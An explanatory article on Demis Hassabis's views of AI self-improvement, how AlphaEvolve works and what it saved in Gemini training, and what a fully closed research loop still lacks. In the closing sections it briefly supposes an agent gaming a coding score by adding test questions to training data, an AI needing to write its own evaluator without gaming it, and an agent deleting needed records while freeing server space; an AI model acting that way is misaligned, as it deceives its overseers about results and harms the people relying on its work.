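# Demis Hassabis on AI self-improvement, AlphaEvolve and automated AI research

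## Hassabis and the idea of AI that improves AI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, explained the merger to employees in *Google DeepMind*. Until 5 August 2026, Hassabis led the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks.

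In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades this idea had little to do with the daily work of AI laboratories. By August 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) was describing Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, that is, to have AI propose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and judge the results. Google DeepMind is in the same race. In Davos in January 2026, according to an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis, Hassabis spoke of "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on".

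### His position, and why the dates matter

The main reason to take Hassabis's views on self-improving AI seriously is that he has directed AI research for sixteen years and, as head of the laboratory, could see results long before outsiders did. But his company also has a large financial stake in the answer. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley at the start of August 2026 that recursive self-improvement is the core investment case behind the whole industry's capital spending, according to 鲍's article *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google spent about $200 billion on AI data centres and equipment that year. Google executives who talk about self-improving AI are therefore also talking to shareholders, so their optimism needs some discounting. Their doubts need less, although doubts that reassure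 regulators can also serve the company.

Hassabis's job changed on 5 August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he still advises the laboratory's leaders and remains chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

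The laboratory's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had by then missed three release deadlines, and three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the company had failed to prioritize AI coding. Coding matters for self-improvement because it is the most direct way for a model to help build other models. On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor.

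Since that day, statements by the head of Google DeepMind have no longer come from Hassabis, but press reports make the two easy to confuse. On 15 November, Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview, called Hassabis the number one figure in Google's AI. Two weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) correctly called Kavukcuoglu the Google DeepMind chief. Kavukcuoglu made the claim in that headline about work he now runs.

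Hassabis's own position has also changed. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation published in the Winter/Spring issue of *Daedalus*, he said he did not think the systems of the day were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. By August he was writing to staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand". Journals are slow to publish, so the earlier remark may well date from 2025.

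### Four things that share a name

Press reports use "self-improvement" for at least four different things, and Hassabis does not hold the same view of all of them.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no examples of human play. It played millions of games against itself and adjusted its neural network based on the results. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs in the world. Training improved its chess, but the learning procedure, network design and code stayed as the engineers had written them, so AlphaZero became no better at building chess programs.

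Continual learning is a separate idea, in which a model goes on learning from experience after its training has ended. For example, an AI assistant in a hospital might misread a local abbreviation on Monday and be corrected by a nurse. If it could learn continually, it would read the abbreviation properly for the whole ward from Tuesday, without an engineer retraining it. Hassabis counts the lack of this ability among the obvious flaws of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. He told Manyika that they "don't continually learn". A model that did would get better at whatever work it was doing, without needing to know anything about building AI.

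Much of the news about recursive self-improvement in 2026 described tools that make human researchers faster. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only one part of research, so progress may not have increased eightfold. Kavukcuoglu claimed in November 2026 that AI systems help Google DeepMind's researchers to design, train and debug the next models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the loop runs on its own. Sekhon had made the same distinction in August. He said that companies already use models to design parts of other models, much as engineers once used steam engines to make the next steam engines, but that the technology was still far from a model that redesigns itself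 entirely.

A closed loop is recursive self-improvement in which no step needs a human. For example, a Gemini model would design its successor, write the training code, run the training, test the result and hand over to the successor, which would repeat the process, all without staff approval. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case alone, and writes that "We are not there yet". Kavukcuoglu credits recursive self-improvement with faster Gemini releases, which doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement because they use the term for different things.

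Even within Google DeepMind, people use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. On 19 November 2026, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) listed it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical paradigms and better coordination between AI agents. This implies that recursive self-improvement, at least in its full form, comes after AGI. Ten days later, Hassabis, who heads the laboratory, credited it with models that Google had already released.

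Hassabis distinguishes between the meanings of self-improvement. According to Sina, he told the investor Reid Hoffman in autumn 2026 that systems can improve through self-play, synthetic data and feedback in mathematics, code and games, because those fields have clear ways to check an answer. He was worried about a closed loop without human review. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that shortened the training of the Gemini models it runs on, falls between these cases. It is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but people choose its problems and decide what counts as success.

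### A model, a search and an objective

Hassabis thinks most of what his laboratory has built follows one method. He gave the fullest account of it to the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). The method starts with problems that have far too many possible answers to try one by one. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, and an average protein could in principle fold into roughly 10^300 shapes.

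The recipe begins with a model, usually a neural network that has learned from data which answers are plausible. The model narrows the space of possible answers to a size that a computer can handle. But a model trained on existing knowledge tends to reproduce it. To get beyond that, Hassabis said, "you need some kind of search process on top", one that tries combinations the data did not contain. The search also needs an objective, a number that measures how good each answer is, so that it can keep the answers that score higher and look further in that direction. Without an objective, the search would be a random walk through a space so large that it would almost never find anything useful.

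In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis uses the same recipe as a test for choosing problems. He asks whether a problem amounts to a huge space of combinations, whether there is enough data (or a simulator that can generate more) to learn its structure, and whether there is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. That quantity is the score in a game, and in a physical system it may be free energy, which a folding protein tends to minimise.

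All this depends on the space having some structure to learn. Hassabis thinks that natural systems generally do, because evolution, erosion and similar processes have shaped them over long periods. Factorising large numbers may be different. He told Fridman that if the numbers hold no pattern, no model will help, leaving only brute force or perhaps a quantum computer. In his Nobel lecture, he offered the general claim as a deliberately provocative conjecture.

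AlphaGo shows the parts working together. In March 2016 the program played five games of Go against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model included a network trained on the games of strong human players, which estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in ten thousand. If AlphaGo had only imitated human players, it would have played something else. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations and spends more effort on those that turn out well. Another network, trained on AlphaGo's games against itself, estimated who was winning in the positions the search reached. The objective was to win. The search kept returning to move 37 even though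 a human player was very unlikely to choose it, and Hassabis credits the search with the discovery.

The recipe describes these systems after the fact, and it fits some better than others. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence in a few passes through one large network, with little that an outsider would call a search. The recipe fits the systems that led to AlphaEvolve more closely.

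### From Go to computer programs

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in October 2022, applied the method to a computation that AI itself relies on. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard way to multiply two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. DeepMind turned the search for faster methods into a single-player game in which each move uses one multiplication and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, played this game and found a method that takes 47, though only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. When the researchers had it optimise for speed on a particular chip, it found methods for large matrices that ran 10 to 20 per cent faster than the usual ones.

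All of this depended on an evaluator, a program that automatically scores proposed solutions. For example, a computer can immediately check whether a multiplication scheme gives the right product. Fields where results can be checked quickly and reliably are called verifiable domains.

AlphaTensor could only search for multiplication schemes, whereas FunSearch, from December 2023, could work on any problem whose solution could be written as a short program and scored by an evaluator. It used a large language model instead of a specialised game-player. In an evolutionary search, the model wrote candidate programs, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the better ones went into a pool. The system then drew examples from the pool for the model to vary in the next round. FunSearch was applied to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a certain kind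 of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It used Gemini models to generate proposals and worked on whole programs instead of short functions. Hassabis described it to Fridman in terms of his recipe, in which language models propose solutions and evolutionary computing on top of them searches for something new. He added that researchers had studied evolutionary methods heavily in the 1990s and early 2000s but could never get them to produce properties beyond those people had put in at the start. He said language models could "perhaps" remove that limit.

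AlphaEvolve can rewrite some of the code that Google uses to train Gemini, which is a form of self-improvement because AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini. The method works most easily where the objective is obvious. For example, a kernel, a small and heavily used routine that carries out a basic computation on a chip, can be scored by how long it takes to run. Somebody still has to judge whether a new research direction is worth pursuing, because it has no such score. Hassabis has answered three separate questions at different times: how much AlphaEvolve has shown, how near a closed loop is, and whether any of this has changed his forecasts or his fears.

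## How AlphaEvolve works and what it did for Gemini

### One cycle of the search

To start a run of AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program to improve and an evaluator to score new versions, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that Google DeepMind published with the system. The program can be crude as long as it runs. The person puts marker comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and everything outside the markers stays fixed. The person also writes the evaluator, usually a Python function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

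The white paper illustrates this with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The marked parts include the network's design and its training settings. The evaluator is outside the markers, so AlphaEvolve cannot rewrite it to get a higher score.

AlphaEvolve starts each cycle by picking one program to improve, and a few others as inspiration, from a database of earlier attempts. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores. In the image example, the prompt contains an early network that labelled 79.6 per cent of images correctly, the current, deeper network that labelled 86.2 per cent correctly, and a request for a new idea to improve the current code. Users can add equations, research papers or their own advice. The language model can also write extra instructions for itself, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

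Two Gemini models then propose changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many ideas, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. A proposal normally contains the exact code to be replaced and its replacement. In the example, the model increases the number of the network's main building blocks from three to six and swaps the training algorithm for a variant that discourages very large weights.

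AlphaEvolve applies the edits and sends the new program to the evaluator, which in this case trains the network and measures how well it classifies images. Fully testing every program would waste a lot of computing, so users can set up a series of increasingly difficult tests. A network that crashes, or that learns nothing from a small sample of images, never reaches the full test. Even so, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines. Another language model can grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the simplicity of the code.

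AlphaEvolve adds the new program to the database with its scores, and the next cycle can build on that program. The database also keeps good programs of different types and lets separate populations evolve side by side, because the pool would soon fill with near copies of one idea if AlphaEvolve always built on the top scorer.

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and drew millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines, run tests for hours on AI chips and optimise several scores at once, and it needs only thousands of samples. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the drop from millions to thousands remarkable and unexpected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025).

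A difference that matters more for self-improvement is that AlphaEvolve gets better as its underlying language model does, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from a larger one. When the researchers replaced the mix of Gemini models with a single small one, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding matrix multiplication methods. So improving Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, but a self-improvement loop also requires AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini.

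### What it saved inside Google

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to Gemini was a faster kernel for multiplying matrices. Large matrices do not fit into a chip's fast memory, so the kernel processes them in smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers either chose it with handwritten rules or ran a new search whenever the shapes changed.

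AlphaEvolve evolved the rule using half of the matrix shapes that the researchers had collected from real users of the kernel. The researchers used the other half to check that the rule worked on new shapes. The score was the kernel's running time on Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The winning rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The risk of errors was low because AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divides up the work, not its mathematics.

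It also cut the time engineers needed from several months to days, according to the white paper, or from weeks to days, according to the launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Google has not published the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but the 23 per cent speedup and the 1 per cent cut in training time give an estimate of about 5.3 per cent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3 per cent, of its old time, which saves 18.7 per cent. If f is the share of training time that the kernel used to take, then 0.187 × f = 0.01, so f is about 0.053. Even eliminating the kernel's running time would therefore have shortened training by only about 5.3 per cent.

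AlphaEvolve would have to find savings elsewhere in the training process to reduce training time further. Ten successive cuts of 1 per cent would reduce it by about 9.6 per cent, since 0.99^10 is roughly 0.904, and halving it would take 69 such cuts.

The other results inside Google have less to do with training Gemini. The largest in absolute terms probably came from Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of free memory, and that memory is then stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory, then

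score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score gets priority. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3, and one with 4 cores and 80 GB free scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, where a second job of the same size would use up exactly what is left. On the other machine, the second job would take the last cores and strand 64 GB.

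The researchers tested the formula in a simulator on past workloads and then on recent ones they had not used to develop it, before Google used it across all its data centres. It recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and by May 2025 it had been running for over a year. Some of that capacity may go to AI research, but Google has not said how much.

AlphaEvolve also made a smaller improvement to a forthcoming TPU by removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so Google would probably have got it anyway.

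AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step, in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Google DeepMind's announcement reports a speedup of up to 32.5 per cent. The white paper reports 32 per cent, and 15 per cent for the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs. These gains were for a model already in use on graphics processors. They make it cheaper to answer users, so they can't be added to the 1 per cent saved in training.

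Davis thought the infrastructure results seemed impressive but said Google had published too little for him to judge them in depth. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, spoke of "substantial impact" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The white paper, which Kohli co-wrote, more cautiously describes the gains from AlphaEvolve improving its own infrastructure and future base models as "moderate", and the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve as "on the order of months". If each 1 per cent cut took three months, ten in a row would take two and a half years, although engineers could work on several at once.

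The feedback loop is also weak at one step, because cutting training time by 1 per cent does very little for Gemini's ability to write code, which AlphaEvolve depends on. It lets Google train the same model slightly sooner, or a slightly larger one for the same money. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route: training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that they can produce similar solutions without a long search. In 2025 they described this as a natural next step and reported no results from it.

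### The mathematical records and what became of them

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs and one more than AlphaTensor's modulo-2 method. The speedup in Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel came entirely from better tile sizes, not from this method.

AlphaEvolve found the scheme with 48 multiplications by rewriting a program that searches for such schemes. The researchers gave it a standard version, which gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, and penalties that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator rounded the results and checked that the scheme was exact. The same approach beat the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes in all. For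 example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a three-by-four matrix by a four-by-seven matrix from 66 to 63.

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-multiplication method as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. They acknowledge in a footnote to the white paper that other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those methods cannot be applied recursively. With a recursive method, each of the 16 entries can itself be a block of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of recursion would need about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve may not have been first, however, because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, point to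 an earlier announcement of a similar result.

Davis doubted that the method had much practical value. It uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. He calculated that the true number of multiplications for real matrices was between 50 and 144.

Dumas and colleagues removed that objection within weeks. Matrix multiplication remains the same problem when the matrices are written in different coordinates, so each change of coordinates turns one 48-multiplication scheme into another with different coefficients. They found a change that leaves only ordinary fractions. Their version works for real numbers and in almost any other number system, except those where 1 + 1 = 0.

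Davis's broader doubt is harder to answer. Written out naively, the new version needs 1,216 additions and scalings, while the schoolbook method needs 48 additions. Dumas and colleagues use software to reduce that number substantially, but the method is still worth using only when the blocks are so large that multiplying them takes far more computation than adding them. Later work, such as *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), has concentrated on making the method more usable. In a revision dated 28 July 2026, Dumas and colleagues still gave 48 as the lowest number of multiplications outside arithmetic modulo 2.

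The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. One improvement concerned the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The number is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven, where the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Davis pointed out that the proven upper limit was 868, so the extra sphere closed only 0.36 per cent of the gap.

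AlphaEvolve raised the record in dimension 11 by only one sphere, to 593. AI agents on a platform called EinsteinArena have since raised it to 604 by building on one another's attempts, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues' own system, Qiushi Engine, set new records in nineteen other dimensions in September 2026, adding one sphere in dimension 25 and 8,736 in dimension 43.

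The success rates in mathematics are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people helped. The mathematicians Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system. Davis complained that Google DeepMind had published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and had not said how much human time or computing any of them took.

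Google DeepMind said in its announcement that most experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, instead reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a good evaluator may take much longer to develop than a first one.

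*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), a larger follow-up study that Tao co-wrote, covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. These results are better evidence of breadth than a single record, and they suggest that the first set was not a fluke. Users still typically supplied the evaluator.

Google is also no longer the only one with the method. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, appeared within three weeks of the launch. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system and reports that this system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not include Google's internal work, where AlphaEvolve had access to Google's chips, data centre records and training code.

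### A year later

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published in May, describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. Engineers now use it regularly in designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, said it had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into the chip. This sounds like a bigger contribution than the 2025 circuit, but Google DeepMind gave no figure for the gain.

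According to the report, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a fast cache, a job that had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent, and its ideas for compilers (the programs that turn code into machine instructions) reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. The report also lists advances by AlphaEvolve in the building blocks of neural networks, but gives no details. It contains no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1 per cent from 2025 remains the only published measurement of how much AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it runs on.

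Google's customers report larger gains. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, after the system had tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Google chose which customers to feature, so this result is unlikely to be typical, but it suggests that the method can improve training speed by more than 1 per cent. Experts had already spent years working on Google's kernel, so Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement.

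Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, ask customers for a starting program and an evaluator, the same division of labour as in the white paper. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains told them, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

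Hassabis was more expansive when AlphaEvolve came out, writing in a May 2025 post that the "flywheels are spinning fast". In business, a flywheel is a process in which each turn makes the next one easier. He had some grounds for saying this, because Gemini models had written code that shortened the training of Gemini models, and a job that used to take engineers weeks or months now took days.

But the white paper from the same month said that each cycle of the loop took months and that the saving in training time was 1 per cent. If the flywheel were gathering speed, the savings would also become larger or more frequent with each new Gemini model. Google may have seen such savings and kept them private for commercial reasons, but neither the 2025 white paper nor the 2026 progress report includes any. "Fast" is therefore a fair description of the engineering work that AlphaEvolve took over,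 but there is no published support in either document for applying it to Gemini's improvement of itself.

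## What Hassabis thinks a closed loop still lacks

Eight months after writing that the flywheels were spinning fast, Hassabis was much less sure that they could turn without people. In Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how likely it was that models would "close the loop". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis called fully closing the loop "an unknown". He thought it was possible but said it might take AGI itself in some domains.

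That addition matters because many people expect self-improvement to lead to AGI. If some domains need AGI before the loop can close, people must first supply the missing abilities there by other means. Genewein also puts AGI before the closed loop. Hassabis has named several missing abilities since July 2025, and some matter more for AI research than others.

### Checking the answer

At Davos, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because their output is verifiable. In the natural sciences, a researcher may need to do an experiment to find out whether a new compound works or a prediction in physics is right, and that takes longer.

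The delay recurs in every round of a search, because each round builds on the results of the last. If a computer can test each candidate in a minute, fifteen rounds of testing could take fifteen minutes. If each candidate is a chemical that takes a week to make and measure, fifteen rounds take at least fifteen weeks, however many laboratories work in parallel. Hassabis made the same point about robots, which he includes in AGI, saying that having "hardware in the loop" may limit how fast a system can improve itself.

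His own laboratory came to a similar view of science six months later. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, calls the validation of a coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Hassabis still ran the laboratory then, so this is hardly independent confirmation. But it suggests that better AI makes the problem more pressing, because agents can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

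AI research is easier to check than chemistry because testing whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate doesn't require a wet laboratory. Hassabis is mainly interested in using AI for science, and his examples of slow checking come from there, so they are weaker evidence about a loop that only has to build better models.

Even so, a score can be misleading. An agent told to raise a model's result on a coding test might add the test questions to the training data, which would raise the score without making the model better at coding. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 that neural networks can find their way through enormous spaces if "you can specify the objective function correctly". With AlphaEvolve, people specify the objective and keep the evaluator where the system cannot rewrite it. In a closed loop, the AI would have to write the evaluator and avoid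 gaming it.

A sound test also measures only what it covers. A new Gemini model might write better code and give worse medical advice, and doctors would have to read its answers to find out. In *Deepmind*, a German summary of a podcast interview, Schock (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu thinks there will never be a benchmark for AGI and expects AGI to show in whether people leave decisions to AI products. If Kavukcuoglu is right, a loop meant to produce AGI has no automatic evaluator for that goal, and has to wait for people to use each new model and decide how far they trust it.

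### Choosing the question

In the July 2025 interview, Hassabis told Fridman that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than solving one. He called the ability to pick the right question a matter of taste. He thought AI might "eventually" solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. But he did not think AI systems at the time could pose a question that a mathematician like Terence Tao would find deep.

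He suggested two tests for this kind of creativity. One was to give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it came up with relativity, as Einstein did. The other was to see whether a system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, which would go well beyond finding a new move like AlphaGo's move 37. At Davos he again called posing the question, or coming up with the theory, "much much harder" than solving existing problems, and said AI might need "one or two missing ingredients" to do it.

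The following year, work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hassabis's "eventually" had been too cautious about how soon AI would solve problems of this difficulty. The proof doesn't count against his view that posing questions is harder, because Bernhard Riemann had posed this one in 1859.

People may now need to give an AI very little mathematical guidance once they have chosen a problem. *Q* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes an account of Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.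 Sumner could easily choose the Riemann hypothesis because generations of mathematicians had already decided it was worth proving.

Most research problems have no such reputation and are not even stated precisely. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the May 2026 study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts needed many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Suppose, for example, that a mathematician wants to fit as many equal circles as possible into a square. The evaluator allows a tiny overlap to absorb rounding errors, and the search uses that allowance to fit in an extra circle. The mathematician has to notice this, decide that it breaks the spirit of the problem, and tighten the rule. Over several rounds of this, the mathematician can learn what the problem really was.

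Google DeepMind has described the system as needing much less help. According to its AlphaEvolve paper, as quoted by METR, the system can study large classes of problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". The word "each" may explain the difference. Once someone has carefully built an evaluator for circles in a square, it needs only small changes to work for circles in a triangle, so later problems take less expert work. A closed loop would have to build the first evaluator too.

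So far, there is far stronger evidence that AI can answer questions than that it can choose them. It is harder to establish whether AI has begun to pose good questions than whether it can prove theorems, because researchers judge a conjecture by the work that follows from it, which can take decades. Some AI-generated conjectures may already be good ones that nobody has recognised. Google DeepMind lists novel hypotheses and experimental design among the things agents may soon contribute to science, so there will be plenty of questions to assess.

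Einstein is also a very high standard for a system that only has to improve the next Gemini model. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by finding better tile sizes, which required no new theory. A loop might make a lot of progress through thousands of such small improvements. Hassabis's obstacle becomes serious if those run out and further progress requires a new idea on the scale of the neural network designs behind today's language models.

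Hassabis's hope that language models would free evolutionary search from what people put in at the start is closely related, and AlphaEvolve's results partly support it. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, it devised the improvements to the search program. But the researchers set the goal, an exact scheme with fewer multiplications, and that goal never changed.

### The messy world and the model that stops learning

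Hassabis's best examples of systems that improve by themselves come from games, and he doubts that their success will carry over easily. "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game," he said in Davos in January 2026, as quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. A chess program can check whether every move in its plan is legal, and its moves can't damage anything outside the board.

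An AI agent working for a company has no such protection. If its task is to free up space on a server, it might delete records that the accountants open once a year. The deletion would look successful for months. By the time anyone complained, the agent might have learned from hundreds of similar apparent successes to delete old records.

Hassabis told Axios about models that "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them". This is continual learning, though Axios called it recursive self-improvement. It would be useful to an automated researcher. After 200 failed experiments, a human researcher has a feel for which ideas are likely to fail. A language model without continual learning can draw on its earlier experiments only through notes that a person or program puts in its prompt. AlphaEvolve works around this by keeping a database of earlier attempts, which grows during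 a run while the Gemini models stay unchanged.

He also thinks AGI needs a world model, which he described to Fridman as a model of the mechanics and physics of the world and the things in it. A system with one would know, for example, that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill its contents. Hassabis said that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a robot body, or at least simulated actions, to learn such things. But Veo 3, Google's video generator, learned from videos to produce clips of about eight seconds in which liquids and materials behave convincingly. He compared its understanding of physics to a child's intuition, well short of a PhD student's grasp of the equations.

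So an ability that Hassabis once thought required acting in the world partly emerged from training on more video. Some of what he now lists as missing could also emerge from more training. A good world model might ease the checking problem by letting a system test ideas in simulation before anyone builds them. This would work less well for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. Hassabis told Fridman that such systems could be difficult to model.

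Near the end of the Davos session, Hassabis said that world models and continual learning would be needed "if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". He was treating them as a fallback rather than as prerequisites for self-improvement.

### Amodei's case for the loop

Amodei expects the first route to work. He argued at Davos that AI companies will build models that are good at coding and AI research, and use them to produce the next generation of models faster. That generation would be better still at both, and so on. Some engineers at Anthropic had already told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish.

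Most of the obstacles Hassabis raises do little to weaken this argument. A model doesn't need to understand chemistry or come up with a question worthy of Einstein to write better training code. If the loop makes it more capable in general, it can learn chemistry later.

Amodei acknowledged that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, and gave chip manufacturing and model training time as examples. Suppose a new model takes six months of research and coding, and another six months of training runs and waiting for chips. If AI makes the research and coding ten times as fast, that work takes 0.6 months and the total falls from 12 months to 6.6. The laboratory then produces models about 1.8 times as fast. Even if research and coding took no time, it could only double its pace.

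AI can also shorten the other six months, as AlphaEvolve did when it cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Better research might also make each training run produce a larger improvement. Amodei therefore expected the loop to speed up progress considerably, but said it was "really hard to predict" by how much.

He thought that his disagreement with Hassabis about timing "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Hassabis's answers suggest that the speed of closing that loop is only part of it. Hassabis said he could "definitely see that working" for coding and mathematics, but he left open how far engineering and mathematics can go towards solving the natural sciences.

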